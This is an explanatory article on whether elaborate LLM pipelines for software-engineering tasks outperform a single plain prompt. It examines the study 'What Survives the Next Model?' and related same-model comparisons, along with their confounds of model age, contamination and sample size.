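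*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) shows a clearer benefit from evolution. The task was to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Every method used the same LLM and task prompt, with ten runs of 64 proposals each. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. A comparison like this, with equal budgets and repeated runs, can justify a pipeline.

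### A single prompt for 35 published techniques

*What Survives the Next Model?* applied the plain-prompt baseline to 35 papers from ICSE 2026. At the conference, 66 papers introduced an LLM-based technique and had usable public materials. The study excluded 19 of them because their inputs were too large. One excluded technique translates entire C projects into Rust, and just having a model read the projects would have cost about $500. The study picked the 35 papers at random from the remaining 47.

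For each paper, an LLM wrote two prompts from the text. Both contained the task, the answer format and at least one worked example, and one also contained the steps of the paper's method. The researchers sent the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no tools and could not revise its answers. They scored the answers with the paper's own metrics and compared the better prompt's score with the published result.

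The single prompt clearly beat 13 of the 35 techniques, had mixed results against 9 and failed to beat 13. These are examples of each:

| Task | Outcome | Original LLM | Original result | Best single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing programs | Beaten | DeepSeek-V3 | 45.9% fixed | 72% fixed |
| Finding flaws in blockchain programs | Mixed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 103 of 111 found, no false alarms | 111 of 111 found, 176 false alarms |
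| Reviewing code for security problems | Not beaten | CodeLlama-7B | F1 of 72% | F1 of 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single prompt outperforms between 37% and 63% of the techniques. The higher figure counts every mixed result as a win for the prompt, which is too generous. In the blockchain example, the prompt found eight more flaws, but its F1 was 56%, compared with 96% for the original tool. In another mixed case, the prompt tied with the original technique on four data sets, lost on two and won on none. Even the lower figure includes a repair technique that beat the prompt on Java, 86% to 66%, but lost on the other ten programming languages.

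### Which strategies held up

Techniques with procedures designed for one kind of problem did best. The paper calls this strategy domain-specific processing, and the plain prompt failed to beat four of the five techniques that used it. The security reviewer in the table is one of them. Another learns rules for translating English requirements into formal logic by comparing its translations with correct ones.

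Techniques that supply the LLM with extra facts about a project also did fairly well against the plain prompt. The prompt beat one of the eight, had mixed results against three and lost to four. One of the four that beat the prompt traces which parts of a blockchain program affect its signature checks, then looks for ways to reuse a signature. It had an F1 of 88%, compared with 40% for the prompt. Describing this method in the prompt didn't help, because Sonnet 4.6 had no way to run the analysis.

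In contrast, the plain prompt beat all three techniques that generate many candidates and select among them, and five of the nine that break a problem into reasoning steps. But all three selection techniques were for writing code, a task where the plain prompt usually won. There are too few papers to separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the task.

The 35 papers also include no pipelines that work on very large projects. A plain prompt can't hold that much code, so including those pipelines would probably have lowered the prompt's success rate.

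### The prompt had a newer model

Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, and most of the original techniques used older or smaller LLMs, such as GPT-4o. A win for the prompt could therefore mean that the pipeline never helped, or that it helped an older model do something a newer one can do alone. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Plain prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Older LLM | 40 | 50 |
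| Newer LLM | 60 | 66 |

The pipeline helps both models here. But a study that compares only the newer LLM's plain prompt with the older LLM's pipeline would report 60 against 50, making the pipeline look worthless. The study would report the same two scores if the older LLM had scored 52 with a plain prompt, in which case the pipeline would have been useless even with the older LLM.

*What Survives the Next Model?* aims to measure how quickly techniques become obsolete, so the newer model is the right choice. However, its results can't show how many of the original papers had a weak baseline.

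Judging by the published results, the choice of model may have mattered. The plain prompt clearly beat 4 of the 19 techniques that used what were then large leading models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). It beat 9 of the 16 that used smaller or cheaper models. The study found no definite pattern, and the difference is only suggestive, partly because papers on writing code often used the smaller models.

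The difference in models makes the prompt's failures more informative than its wins. The security reviewer built on CodeLlama-7B had nearly twice the F1 of the prompt on Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model. Training the reviewer for the task evidently added something that a better general model did not supply.

### Partial data sets and old benchmarks

The researchers spent at most $15 on each paper, which covered the full data set for 15 papers, 10 to 70% of it for 16, and 5 to 7% for the other four. Their random sampling does not favor either side on average, but small samples make close results unreliable. With 100 problems and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. None of the 13 clear wins came from the four smallest samples.

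Taking the better of two prompts also slightly favored the plain prompt. In predicting which GitHub conversations would turn hostile, the two prompts had F1 scores of 90.9% and 85.8%, while the original technique had 90.1%. The paper counts this as a clear win for the plain prompt. One vulnerability detection result also depended on the choice of prompt.

Contamination is harder to assess. Four of the papers used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that has been public since 2021, and the single prompt solved at least 99% of the problems each time. The older LLMs had probably seen them too, but Sonnet 4.6's training data could include several more years of published solutions.

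Contamination may even favour a plain prompt over a pipeline that uses the same LLM. If the LLM has memorised the correct answer, extra steps can't improve its correctness but can introduce errors. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested techniques meant to make LLM-written code more readable, efficient or secure. With the two strongest models, nearly all the techniques lowered the share of correct programs on an extended version of HumanEval, in one case by almost 10 points. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, no technique made a clear difference to correctness.

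### Comparisons on the same model

Measuring the other two scores for the 35 papers would distinguish between the explanations. Running the same prompts on the original LLMs would show which pipelines helped with those models. This should be fairly cheap, because the scoring programs already exist and the simpler prompt cost an average of $6.50 per paper on Sonnet 4.6, though some of the older LLMs may no longer be available. Running the pipelines on Sonnet 4.6 would show which ones still help, but this is harder, especially for techniques that involve training the model.

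The benefit of prompt engineering over a plain prompt may depend on the model family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) found in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* that structured prompts helped less on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, or even did harm. Newer Qwen models still benefited substantially from some of the same techniques.

Several studies have already compared other sets of techniques on the same model. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 older approaches on newer models. GPT-4o solved 90.4% of HumanEval with a plain prompt and 96.3% with AgentCoder, a pipeline that writes tests, runs them and revises the code. Without the test results and revisions, AgentCoder solved only 87.8%, so its gain came from running the code rather than from its elaborate prompts.

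*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested a much simpler pipeline that also uses test results. It called GPT-4 up to five times, raising the temperature slightly between attempts and stopping when the code passed the example tests supplied with each problem. This was about as accurate on HumanEval as the best of the complex agents tested, one of which cost more than 50 times as much.

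For unit tests, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) asked *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* They compared four published tools with a basic prompt on six Java projects. Their baseline is a little more than a plain prompt, because it gives the LLM up to five chances to fix failing tests. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| | Line coverage, all code | Average line coverage without Event-ruler | Requests to the LLM |
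|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50.0% | 51.9% | 11,718 |
| HITS | 42.4% | 56.0% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 41.0% | 54.8% | 8,413 |
| CoverUp | 38.9% | 52.5% | 12,264 |
| TestSpark | 23.7% | 26.4% | 7,963 |

The basic prompt had the highest total coverage and mutation score with GPT-4o-mini, and its lead in line coverage was larger with two other LLMs. However, the GPT-4o-mini result depends heavily on one project, Event-ruler, where the basic prompt covered 46% of the lines and none of the four tools covered more than 16%. All four tools ran inside the same framework, so a shared set-up problem could have caused their low coverage. In a simple average of the other five projects, three of the tools did slightly better than the basic prompt. The conclusion that the tools offer no advantage is therefore too strong, but HITS needed about twice as many requests for a small and uncertain gain.

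Kadam made the largest comparison, testing 66 techniques for improving code quality on one LLM, Gemma 4 31B. On the quality each technique was designed to improve, 51 scored higher than a single answer from the LLM. A stronger baseline generated several answers with the same budget as the technique and used a static analyser to help pick the best. Only one technique clearly beat this baseline, and 22 were clearly worse. If all 66 had been as good as the baseline, one or two would have appeared to beat it by chance.

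One person set up all 66 techniques, so some probably performed below their best. The analyser may also have helped the baseline on targets that depend on similar warnings. But in a separate test of ten techniques on four LLMs, the baseline usually matched or beat planning, self-correction and review by a second LLM, even on measures that weren't used to choose the baseline's answers. Much of these pipelines' apparent benefit came from giving the LLM more attempts.
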